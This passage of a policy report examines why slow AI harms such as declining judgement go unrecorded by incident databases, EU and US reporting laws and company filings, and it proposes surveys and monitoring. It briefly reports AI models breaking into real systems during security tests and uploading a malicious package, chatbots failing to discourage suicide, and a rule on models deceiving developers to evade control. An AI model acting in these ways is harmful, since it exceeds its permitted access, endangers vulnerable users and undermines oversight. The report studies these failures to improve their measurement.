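The rate in 2025 was therefore about 0.56 times the 2024 rate, a fall of 44 per cent. (The paper prints the division for this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.) The total still rose by two thirds because the number of these conversations tripled. Readers need both figures, because they would conclude from the total alone that chatbots had become more dangerous, and would miss about 1.6 million additional harmful conversations if they looked only at the rate.

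The same figures show why the number of entries grew so much faster. In 2024 the database had 0.83 entries for every million harmful conversations, and in 2025 it had three, or 3.6 times as many. The sixfold increase can then be divided into its parts:

3 (exposure) × 0.56 (harm per exposure) × 3.6 (entries per harmful conversation) ≈ 6.

By these estimates, more frequent recording contributed more to the increase than growth in use did, and the chatbots became safer. If only the individual cases are counted, entries rose from two to six and the recording factor falls to 1.8, but the conclusion about safety is the same.

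The OECD monitor overstated the number of cases in another way. It had 77 matching entries for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, three cases remained, involving four people.

The estimates are rough because they extend one company's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that may respond quite differently, and assume that the share of users in crisis stayed the same for two years. OpenAI measured undesirable responses in conversations it had chosen as challenging, so the rate in ordinary ones may have been lower and the totals too high. An undesirable response also doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59 per cent probability that exposure had grown while the rate fell, and about a 10 per cent probability that the rate had risen. They could not classify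 the trend in the remaining cases.

Their method also requires countable harmful events. It works for conversations in which a chatbot fails to discourage suicide, because people broadly agree on what a bad response looks like, but value drift has no comparable unit. Heavy news coverage doesn't guarantee good measurement either. When the researchers tried the method on AI cyberattacks, they could not classify the trend, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported.

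### How two kinds of incident reached the news

Chatbot-linked suicides and the 2026 break-ins by AI models during security tests both became prominent news stories. Each had things that a slow harm lacks:

| | Chatbot-linked suicide | Break-in during a test | Slow loss of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | A teenager with a grieving family | The organisation whose system the model entered | Millions of people who feel fine |
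| **Event** | A death | An unauthorised entry | None |
| **Alleged culprit** | The chatbot's maker | The company testing the model | Many companies, and the users themselves |
| **Document** | Chat transcripts and a lawsuit | The company's own account | Years of private conversations |

Lawsuits have put private conversations with chatbots into the public record, where reporters could quote them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old boy who spent months in a close relationship with a character on Character.AI, a companion service, before his death by suicide in 2024. His mother sued the company that October, and her complaint quoted his conversations. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their complaint included long extracts from their son's exchanges with ChatGPT. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed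 to settle several suits over harm to teenagers.

The boy's dependence on the chatbot was a slow harm that became news because he died. Jiao and colleagues classified the harm as loss of life, though they recorded the main failure as overreliance or misleading human-like design. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule. If he had lived and gradually withdrawn from his friends, there would probably have been no lawsuit and no entry in the incident records.

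The break-ins became public by a different route, which depended heavily on the companies' willingness to explain them. An outsider could hardly have pieced together what happened inside the tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

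Under the AI Incident Database's rules, unauthorised access to a real system is an incident, but a demonstration that harms nobody outside the test is normally classed as an issue or as out of scope. If the network settings had been correct, the same models could have behaved just as recklessly towards simulated targets without creating an incident. The database therefore records what AI systems have done to somebody, and is much less informative about how they tend to behave.

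An identifiable culprit seems to matter less than the other three. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had a report tagged as a response, such as a public acknowledgement from the company involved. Many incidents in which a large technology company both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response. Incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes, seemed to provoke the strongest demands for new laws. The sample is small and depends on what the news covered, but it suggests that an obvious victim can attract attention even when no culprit can be identified.

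### Excessive attention or effective attention?

Both kinds of incident received far more coverage than a slow harm would, but that doesn't show that society overreacted. For chatbot-linked suicides, experts have no settled estimate against which to judge the response. A handful of deaths is few among hundreds of millions of users, but 0.15 per cent of the roughly 850 million people who used ChatGPT each week in December 2025 is nearly 1.3 million people in serious distress. Some would have died whatever the chatbot said, and the chatbot may have helped others stay alive. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would have to subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

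The attention may have improved OpenAI's responses, but the timing only partly supports this. The share of undesirable responses fell most, from about 60 per cent to 20 per cent, with a model that OpenAI released in early August 2025, before the Raine family sued. It fell to 8 per cent after the lawsuit. Official pressure has continued since then, with eight state attorneys general suing OpenAI in October 2026, partly over claims that its chatbot had assisted or failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. If 4 million conversations a year went wrong, as the estimates suggest, the court cases were signs of a much larger problem, and it would be hard to call the response excessive.

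Concern about the break-ins is also hard to dismiss as an overreaction. The incidents showed that capable models could attack real targets when a safeguard failed, which gave people reason to care about more than the immediate damage. The specialists in the Delphi survey had already ranked dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks among the most severe AI risks. The public may also have paid less attention than the headlines suggest, since most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident.

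### 1,331 incidents involving children

Harm to children should be easier to notice than harm to adults, because parents and teachers watch for it. In a study published in October 2026, Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could plausibly have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

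Sexualised depictions of children and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. There were 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers warn that this ranking reflects what reaches the public. Dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems develop in private and rarely produce a distinct event, so they are probably undercounted.

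Several types of harm in the researchers' scheme had no entries, including loss of creativity and erosion of trust in public information. Some of these zeros may result from how the researchers classified incidents rather than from what the databases leave out. For example, "anxiety / distress" had no entries, while a separate category called "emotional distress" had 36. The researchers also gave each incident only one type of harm to the individual and one to society, so if a chatbot had both encouraged a child to self-harm and made the child less creative, the loss of creativity would probably not have appeared in the results.

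The records included some slow harms. Overreliance or misleading human-like design was the main failure in 146 incidents, though the researchers treat this classification as provisional because the two people who classified the failures often disagreed. But every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator, platform or other third party, and none from the child. An adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot may have nobody who would notice and report it, so the undercount could well be worse for adults.

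### What the entries can't reveal

Nobody can calculate the undercount from the databases alone. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two lists, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose one list contains 100 cases, a second contains 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list contains 40 per cent of the cases on the first. If the lists are independent, it probably contains about 40 per cent of all cases, which implies a total of about 200. The two lists contain 140 different cases, so about 60 are missing from both.

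AI incident databases violate the assumption of independence because they draw on much of the same news. A story big enough to enter one database is likely to enter another, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Comparing two databases also cannot reveal harms that never become news, since neither records them. Mengesha and colleagues accept that harms too private or diffuse for individual reports require other evidence, such as prevalence surveys and company data.

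Atherton and McGregor caution that a lack of records does not show that a country or industry has had no incidents. It also doesn't show that there are unrecorded ones. The databases would contain almost nothing about value drift whether it were happening everywhere or not at all.

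## Which AI risks reach regulators and company reports

Governments can order companies to report harm from AI, and companies also describe the risks of their business to investors and the public. Either kind of report could include a warning about a slow harm that never made the news. But the reporting laws in force in December 2026 leave slow harms out, and so do most large companies. Both also leave out several sudden dangers, so slowness can't fully explain the omissions.

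### What triggers a report

The main reporting rules come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
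| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

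*Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the outcomes in the first row. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company must report an incident once it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The deadline is normally 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law.

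Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, policing or education. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which companies would have to report under Article 73. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

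*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The text published by activeMind.legal doesn't specify a number of days for reporting. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for these models, which sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

California's threshold is much higher. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a catastrophic risk would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident and to involve particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says large developers must report, while the Assembly's analysis and Wharton's *Developments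 in Accountable AI* apply the duty to all frontier developers, which fits the wording of the law better. Members of the public can also report, but only events that meet the same definition.

Even a harm that qualifies for reporting may not reach the public. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, although officials must send an anonymised summary to the governor and legislature each year. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it keeps the information from journalists and campaigners who might amplify it.

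### A harm that nobody would have to report

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 20 million regular users in Europe and 20 million in the United States. Over three years, updates make it slightly more agreeable. The developer's research finds that regular users correctly judge 68 per cent of claims about health, money and politics, down from 70 per cent. Nobody has died or complained, but worse decisions have cost the average user $100.

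Article 73 would not apply, even after 2027. The European Commission says chatbots and AI companions need only meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. If schools used the same chatbot to grade pupils, it would probably count as high-risk. But a slight loss of judgement would still not be a serious harm to health or property, and the chatbot would not have malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

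Fundamental rights offer the best legal argument for a report. The EU bans some manipulative uses of AI that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a lawyer might argue that years of flattery from a chatbot qualify. The definition of a widespread infringement refers to the "collective interests" of people in several countries, so EU law can recognise a harm spread across a population. However, someone would first have to show that the company had broken a rule, and making a chatbot more agreeable is not obviously illegal.

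Article 55 would cover the underlying model if it were among the most capable, but its reporting duty also depends on a serious incident. A user's death after following bad advice might require a report. That report would be about the death, and would mention the two-point fall in everyone else's judgement only as background, if at all.

The total loss would be 20 million × $100 = $2 billion, twice the financial threshold in California's law. It still wouldn't count, because it would come from millions of separate decisions and involve none of the dangers the law lists. New York's law wouldn't require a report either, even once it takes effect. So in December 2026 the developer could discover and measure this harm without having to report it as an incident under any of these rules.

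The same rules exclude some sudden harms. A chatbot-linked suicide might be reportable under Article 55, which covers deaths that a model causes indirectly, but normally not in California, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and the developer has not lost control of the model. The break-ins by AI models during security tests in 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries, so most of them would probably also fall outside California's definition.

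Lawmakers have good reasons for these limits. An investigator can examine a crash, but a two-point fall in a national average leaves no comparable event to investigate, and the cause may be social media or worse schools rather than AI. Companies would also struggle to comply with a duty to report any change in how their users think. Incident reporting is poorly suited to this kind of harm, as it would have been to the harm from leaded petrol.

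California requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if no damage has been done. The rule applies if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawmakers could also require reports of a measured change in users, but they would have to choose the measure and decide how large a change was worrying.

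### Duties to keep watching

The EU rules that require companies to look for problems continuously come closer to covering slow harm. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". A decline in 20 million people's judgement could reasonably count as such an effect.

A company could plausibly reply that the Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Conlon and Schwardmann's tests suggest that flattery doesn't require an advanced model. The harm could therefore be large and widespread but still fall outside the definition.

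The code of practice names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to diffuse epistemic harm, but the term fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that agrees too readily. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, which could include slow harms, but they have considerable discretion over whether to identify them.

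Measure 3.5 of the code requires companies to keep collecting information after they release a model. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to review experience of their use and identify any need for corrective action. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the code nor the Act specifies how to analyse the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, with a template that the July regulation's preamble describes as voluntary.

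The rules don't specify what to measure in users, how long to follow them or which earlier period to compare them with, so a company could collect a lot of data and still miss the harm. If it relied on complaints and satisfaction scores, it might record an agreeable chatbot as an improvement, since users in *Who's in Charge?* tended to like the riskier conversations.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The company must assess risks at least once a year, including risks to civic discourse and users' mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit. The EU's July regulation makes these assessments the starting point for supervising such AI. The Act probably imposes the strongest existing duty to look for diffuse epistemic harm. But it sets no threshold for an unacceptable decline in public judgement, and it doesn't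 cover a standalone chatbot unless officials designate it as a very large platform or search engine.

California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the usual interval as three months. But the summaries concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could meet the requirement without mentioning a gradual loss of influence or judgement.

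International experts have given these harms more explicit attention. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses risks to human autonomy alongside effects on jobs. It covers early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its answers without checking. Official bodies are therefore probably aware of the problem, but the review creates no legal duties and doesn't define how much autonomy people would have to lose before governments should act.

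### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Companies can mention a risk even when no law requires it. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 listed companies. The sample included the world's 100 largest by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

The researchers searched company websites in January and February 2026 and later invited the companies to send corrections, but only 16 replied. The final collection of 539 documents included an annual report from every company. A language model checked passages about AI against the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, and people reviewed the classification for each company and risk. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

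Among the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk at all. To estimate the figure for the top 1,000, the researchers gave each randomly chosen company a weight of nine, because it stood for nine companies. The result was 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70. This implies that about 65 of the 100 randomly chosen companies acknowledged nothing:

(0.1 × 32%) + (0.9 × 65%) ≈ 62%.

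The table shows selected risks, including those closest to the slow ones.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6.1% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
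| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 0% | 0% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |

The smallest figures are imprecise. The 0.4 per cent for loss of human agency comes from four of the 100 largest companies and none in the random sample, and the true share could be as high as 3.1 per cent. Even so, one in six of the largest companies recognised that AI can give people false information, but none mentioned loss of consensus reality, the wider effect on what a society agrees is true.

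The 62 per cent figure overstates neglect, because some of these companies have little reason to discuss AI. The 25 mining, food, construction and similar companies in the top 100 acknowledged 0.6 risks on average, compared with 7.1 for companies in the information sector. Neglect is harder to excuse among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the sample. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

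A company may also be acting on risks it doesn't mention publicly. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks, while 68 acknowledged a specific risk. They rarely explained which risk each measure addressed, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the measures would help with overreliance or loss of agency.

The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew it. Both have published a good deal about dangerous capabilities, and *Who's in Charge?*, one of the most detailed searches for slow harm, came partly from Anthropic. The low figures describe large listed companies and are a poor guide to what every leading AI developer acknowledges.

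### What companies had told investors

Companies listed on American exchanges must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when buying or selling shares. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with actual AI incidents.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three main databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into MIT's 24 categories, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could see whether the company had warned of that kind of risk beforehand and whether it did afterwards.

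- In 44.5 per cent of cases, the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident.
- In 5.2 per cent, it disclosed the risk only afterwards.
- In 0.4 per cent, it had disclosed the risk but then dropped it.
- In 50 per cent, it disclosed the risk neither before nor after.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as security flaws and wrong answers, but for only 2 per cent of social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. They disclosed it for none of the 65 incidents of harm to the information ecosystem.

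Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports some AI risks but not others, as two incidents from November 2024 show. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the Gemini incident both before and after it happened, but never covered the type in the search incident.

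A company that lists many risks will sometimes match an incident by luck. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have warned in advance of about 29 per cent of the social system harms, but they actually warned of 1 per cent. The gap also appeared within individual companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it doesn't merely reflect which companies cause which harms.

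Counting matches is a lenient test, since nearly half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. However, these filings exist to inform investors. A company that omits a harm to society because it poses no financial risk may know about the harm and may still be following the law.

### Slowness or the size of the bill?

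The filings help test whether companies leave out social harms because they develop slowly, since the comparison includes only harms that produced an event or at least a traceable episode. The fall in traffic to the Turkish news outlets, for example, was measurable and happened at a particular time. If slowness were the main reason for corporate silence, we would expect companies to have disclosed many more of these harms. They almost never did, so something else must be keeping these risks out of the filings.

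Allmendinger and colleagues think that liability, or more broadly whether a harm is likely to cost the company money, explains which AI risks get reported. Somebody who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. Damage to public debate affects everyone a little and rarely gives anyone a legal claim. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that companies report the risks that affect their own finances.

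This helps to explain the result that least fits a simple theory of neglect. A quarter of the largest companies acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity, which is slow and diffuse, but only 4 per cent mentioned dangerous capabilities, which could cause a sudden disaster. The table sorts a few of the risks by speed and by who would probably suffer most of the harm. The sorting is a judgement, and the percentages are for the 100 largest companies.

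| | Company could face much of the cost | Others would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Weapons and cyberattacks: 35% | Dangerous capabilities: 4% |
| **Slow** | Devaluation of human creativity: 25% | Loss of human agency: 4%; loss of consensus reality: 0% |

In this small set, who bears the harm matters much more than how quickly it occurs. The creativity category includes AI that reproduces people's art, music, writing and code, which can lead to copyright claims. Some companies may therefore have worried about lawsuits or lost sales and given little thought to whether culture was becoming more uniform. Companies acknowledged the creativity risk 67 per cent of the time in sectors that experts judged extremely vulnerable to it, compared with 17 per cent in moderately vulnerable sectors.

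Fraud also supports the liability explanation. Scams are sudden, but companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 42 per cent of fraud incidents. Most of the victims were outsiders, and American law largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. But liability doesn't explain why companies also failed to disclose the relevant risk in more than half of the discrimination and privacy incidents, where the victims could often take action. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed AI risks of any kind, perhaps because a single incident is financially trivial for companies that large.

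Familiarity probably matters too. Companies have written about discrimination and privacy for decades, but few executives would recognise the phrase "loss of consensus reality". Environmental harm is slow and falls mostly on other people, yet 16 per cent of the largest companies acknowledged it, perhaps because they already report their emissions. Companies can start such reporting because the law requires it. After Britain made listed companies report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers, according to work by Downar and colleagues that Saeri and colleagues cite.

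But growing familiarity with AI has done little to bring social harms into company filings. As ChatGPT and its competitors made AI part of ordinary business, the share of all incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share only fell from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since. Executives have heard of disinformation by now, so ignorance is a weak explanation for leaving it out.

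Commercial interest is harder to test because it can either encourage or discourage disclosure. A warning about overreliance might discourage customers, but in a filing it can also protect a company from investors who later claim that it misled them. Tesla disclosed the risks of its driver-assistance systems before most of the related accidents, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap left the risks of their chatbots largely undisclosed. MIT's scheme puts unsafe reliance on a car and on a chatbot in the same category, but a crash is sudden, visible and likely to lead to a lawsuit or recall. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences matters most.

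Slowness also makes it harder to hold a company liable for a harm. To win compensation, a person usually has to prove that they suffered a loss and that the company caused it. Someone whose judgement has become slightly worse over three years would struggle to prove either, even with a clear right to sue. This is partly why slow harms cost companies little, and that low cost may be part of the reason they stay out of company reports.

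## How to rank and monitor risks that give few warnings

Slow AI risks produce few complaints, incident reports or company disclosures, whether they are harmless or doing harm that nobody has noticed. Anyone deciding how much to spend on them therefore has to judge how far the lack of reports is evidence that they are harmless.

### How much silence counts

Suppose an official puts the chance that chatbots are already damaging people's judgement on a large scale at 30 per cent. Five years pass without a scandal, a major lawsuit or a surge in complaints. If there were no harm, the official would expect this silence 95 per cent of the time, because even a harmless product can set off a false alarm. Let *q* be the chance that real harm would also stay silent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of harm after five quiet years is

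(0.30 × *q*) ÷ (0.30 × *q* + 0.70 × 0.95).

All the figures are illustrative, but they show how much depends on *q*.

| Chance that real harm would stay silent (*q*) | Chance of harm after five quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 95% | 30% |

A lack of reports is strong evidence against a harm that people would normally notice and report, such as a wave of AI cyberattacks on hospitals, but very weak evidence against a small loss of accuracy among millions of people who feel fine.

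Even at 80 per cent, though, silence lowers the estimate slightly. It would raise the estimate only if silence were more likely with real harm than without it. If a campaigner points out that the theory predicts a lack of complaints, that explains why silence doesn't disprove the theory, but it isn't a reason to believe it more.

The weak point is the choice of *q*, since anyone attached to a theory can pick a high value. AI companies could help to estimate it. When testing reveals that an earlier update made a model less accurate, they could check whether users complained at the time. If users had noticed only two in ten such faults, *q* for that kind of fault would be about 80 per cent.

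A deliberate check can be much more informative than waiting. Suppose the official, whose estimate is now 27 per cent, commissions a study that would detect real harm 75 per cent of the time and would report harm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. If the study finds nothing, the estimate falls to 9 per cent. If it finds harm, the estimate rises to 73 per cent. The official would learn more from either result than from another five quiet years.

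### Should neglected risks get extra weight?

Saeri and colleagues summarise the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, and to divide their effort in proportion to the expected harm. Under that rule, the effort a risk receives does not depend on whether anyone else is already working on it.

A risk's neglect should make some difference to its ranking, because extra money usually achieves less as more is spent on the same problem. Suppose a well-studied AI risk has an expected loss of $100 billion, and another $10 million of work would reduce that loss by 0.01 per cent, or $10 million. A second risk has an expected loss of only $10 billion, but hardly anyone has studied it, and the same money would reduce the loss by 1 per cent, or $100 million. The next $10 million is better spent on the smaller risk. This holds only if the work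 would help, and sometimes people neglect a problem because nobody knows what to do about it.

Irreversibility is another reason to act early. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity's loss of influence could become effectively permanent, so by the time there is proof, it might be too late to respond. A baseline also can't be recorded after the fact, so it is worth recording one now, even if the risk turns out to be small.

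Slow risks may also need a budget that can't be diverted to emergencies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which governments repeatedly switch to emergency relief when an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the economy keeps shrinking. The scenario is speculative, but officials will probably put an immediate crisis ahead of a slow trend if they have to choose between them each month.

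One argument against giving neglected risks extra weight is that the experts may be wrong. Most of the researchers who predicted the results of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments got the direction of the effect wrong. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Extra weight would multiply any such error. It would also favour untestable claims, because a risk with no evidence either way will always look neglected to the people who believe in it.

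False alarms can also do harm. Hansen and Tickner found few genuine false alarms among their 88 cases, but one involved a vaccination programme that caused deaths. Restricting chatbots on weak evidence would take useful advice away from people, including some who can't easily see a doctor or pay a lawyer.

There is a strong case for spending the same money and staff time on acute risks. The specialists in the Delphi survey put weapons and cyberattacks among the AI risks most likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Warnings of extinction don't seem to make readers care less about present harms, but an engineer who spends a month measuring people's judgement can't spend that month securing a model. An engineered pandemic would also be irreversible, so irreversibility is not a reason to rank slow risks above acute ones.

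Most of these objections apply much more strongly to restricting AI than to studying its effects. Suppose a slow harm would cost $2 billion, and a monitoring programme has an even chance of detecting it early enough to halve the loss. If the chance of harm is 27 per cent, the programme is worth 0.27 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $135 million. If the chance is 4 per cent, it is worth $20 million. Before allowing for the cost of any false alarms, a $50 million programme would pay for itself only in the first case, so the choice of *q* can decide whether monitoring is worthwhile.

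Neglect is a good reason to investigate a risk sooner, but not to raise the estimate of how likely or how bad the harm is, because doing both would count the same fact twice.

### When experts and the public disagree

Ranking risks also means deciding how much each kind of harm matters, and scholars have long disagreed about how much say the public should have. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that mental shortcuts and social pressures lead people to exaggerate many dangers. He wanted experts who were insulated from politics and used cost-benefit analysis to make more of the decisions.

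Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should be. For instance, someone who distrusts big business may readily believe that a factory is dangerous, while an admirer of free enterprise doubts it. They thought this explained why both the public and experts disagree among themselves about risk, and why the arguments become so bitter. If public fears express values, expert cost-benefit analysis removes those values from the law along with the mistakes. Kahan and colleagues allowed that this might be the best defence of Sunstein's plan, since it could keep the law out of a divisive fight over whose ideal society to endorse.

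Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of people's limited ability to reason. He argued that people sometimes fear things that pose little danger and sometimes neglect serious risks, partly because of culture. Officials should respect the public's values, he wrote, but "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews also pervade expert assessments, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public perceptions as faulty reasoning.

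In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan described a decade of further research. In several surveys, the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most polarised on subjects including climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. If mental shortcuts caused these conflicts, those people should have agreed more with one another and with experts.

That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes more careful thought will settle disputes about risk. It is less of a problem for Sunstein's point about facts, because when careful reasoners disagree about whether humans are warming the climate, one side is still wrong.

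With slow AI risks, it helps to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Whether chatbot users have become less accurate is a factual question that a vote can't settle. Whether a small loss of accuracy is acceptable in exchange for quick, free advice depends on values, as do almost all questions about value drift. Experts can also be more complacent than the public. In Pew's survey, the public was much more worried than AI experts about people losing touch with one another. Kahan and Slovic's argument gives officials a reason to take that worry seriously even if experts think it minor, while Sunstein's gives them a reason to check whether people are losing touch.

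It would be sensible for researchers to choose how to measure a harm and for elected bodies to decide how much of it is acceptable, preferably before anyone has seen the results. Sunstein's remedy of giving more decisions to insulated experts has a particular drawback for gradual disempowerment, because it is one way for the public to lose influence, and the experts may themselves rely on AI.

### Testing the same abilities year after year

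A prevalence survey measures how common something is in a population, and repeating it with new samples shows a trend. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Rock Health survey that found 32 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. This measures exposure but not harm. To track whether people's judgement is declining, researchers have to test them on problems with known answers, because people can't report a decline they haven't noticed.

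In 2022 and 2023, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested literacy, numeracy and problem-solving among about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. In most of them, average literacy had fallen or stalled over the previous decade. Few people had used a chatbot by then. If scores fall again in the next round, anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would blame AI for a decline that had already begun.

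Long-running panels follow the same people, so they can show whether someone's abilities changed after they started using AI heavily. The US Health and Retirement Study, for example, has interviewed older Americans and tested their memory every two years since 1992. But panel results can mislead. Participants improve at tests they have taken before, which can hide a decline, and the people who are struggling most may drop out. Someone whose memory is already failing may also turn to AI for help, which would make AI look like the cause.

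*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on research into environmental hazards to distinguish personal exposure to AI from ambient exposure, much as smoking differs from breathing dirty city air. A person who never opens a chatbot may still read AI-written news and take advice from a doctor who uses one. Comparing users with non-users would therefore understate the harm, because non-users are exposed too, though less. The paper also argues that existing experiments can't adequately capture chronic effects on a whole population. Comparing towns or professions that adopted AI at different times might help, if they were otherwise similar enough.

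### Reports from users and records from companies

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers rather than waiting for news coverage, and they don't require proof that the drug was responsible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar system for AI and cites American schemes for vaccines, aircraft and cars as models.

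*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on a small set of 185 reports, some of them from people close to the user. The form for these people asked how the user's behaviour had changed and whether the user had withdrawn from real relationships. Relatives may well notice changes that the user does not. But the people who come forward already believe that a chatbot did harm, and nobody knows how many other users had the same experience without reporting it, or had no trouble.

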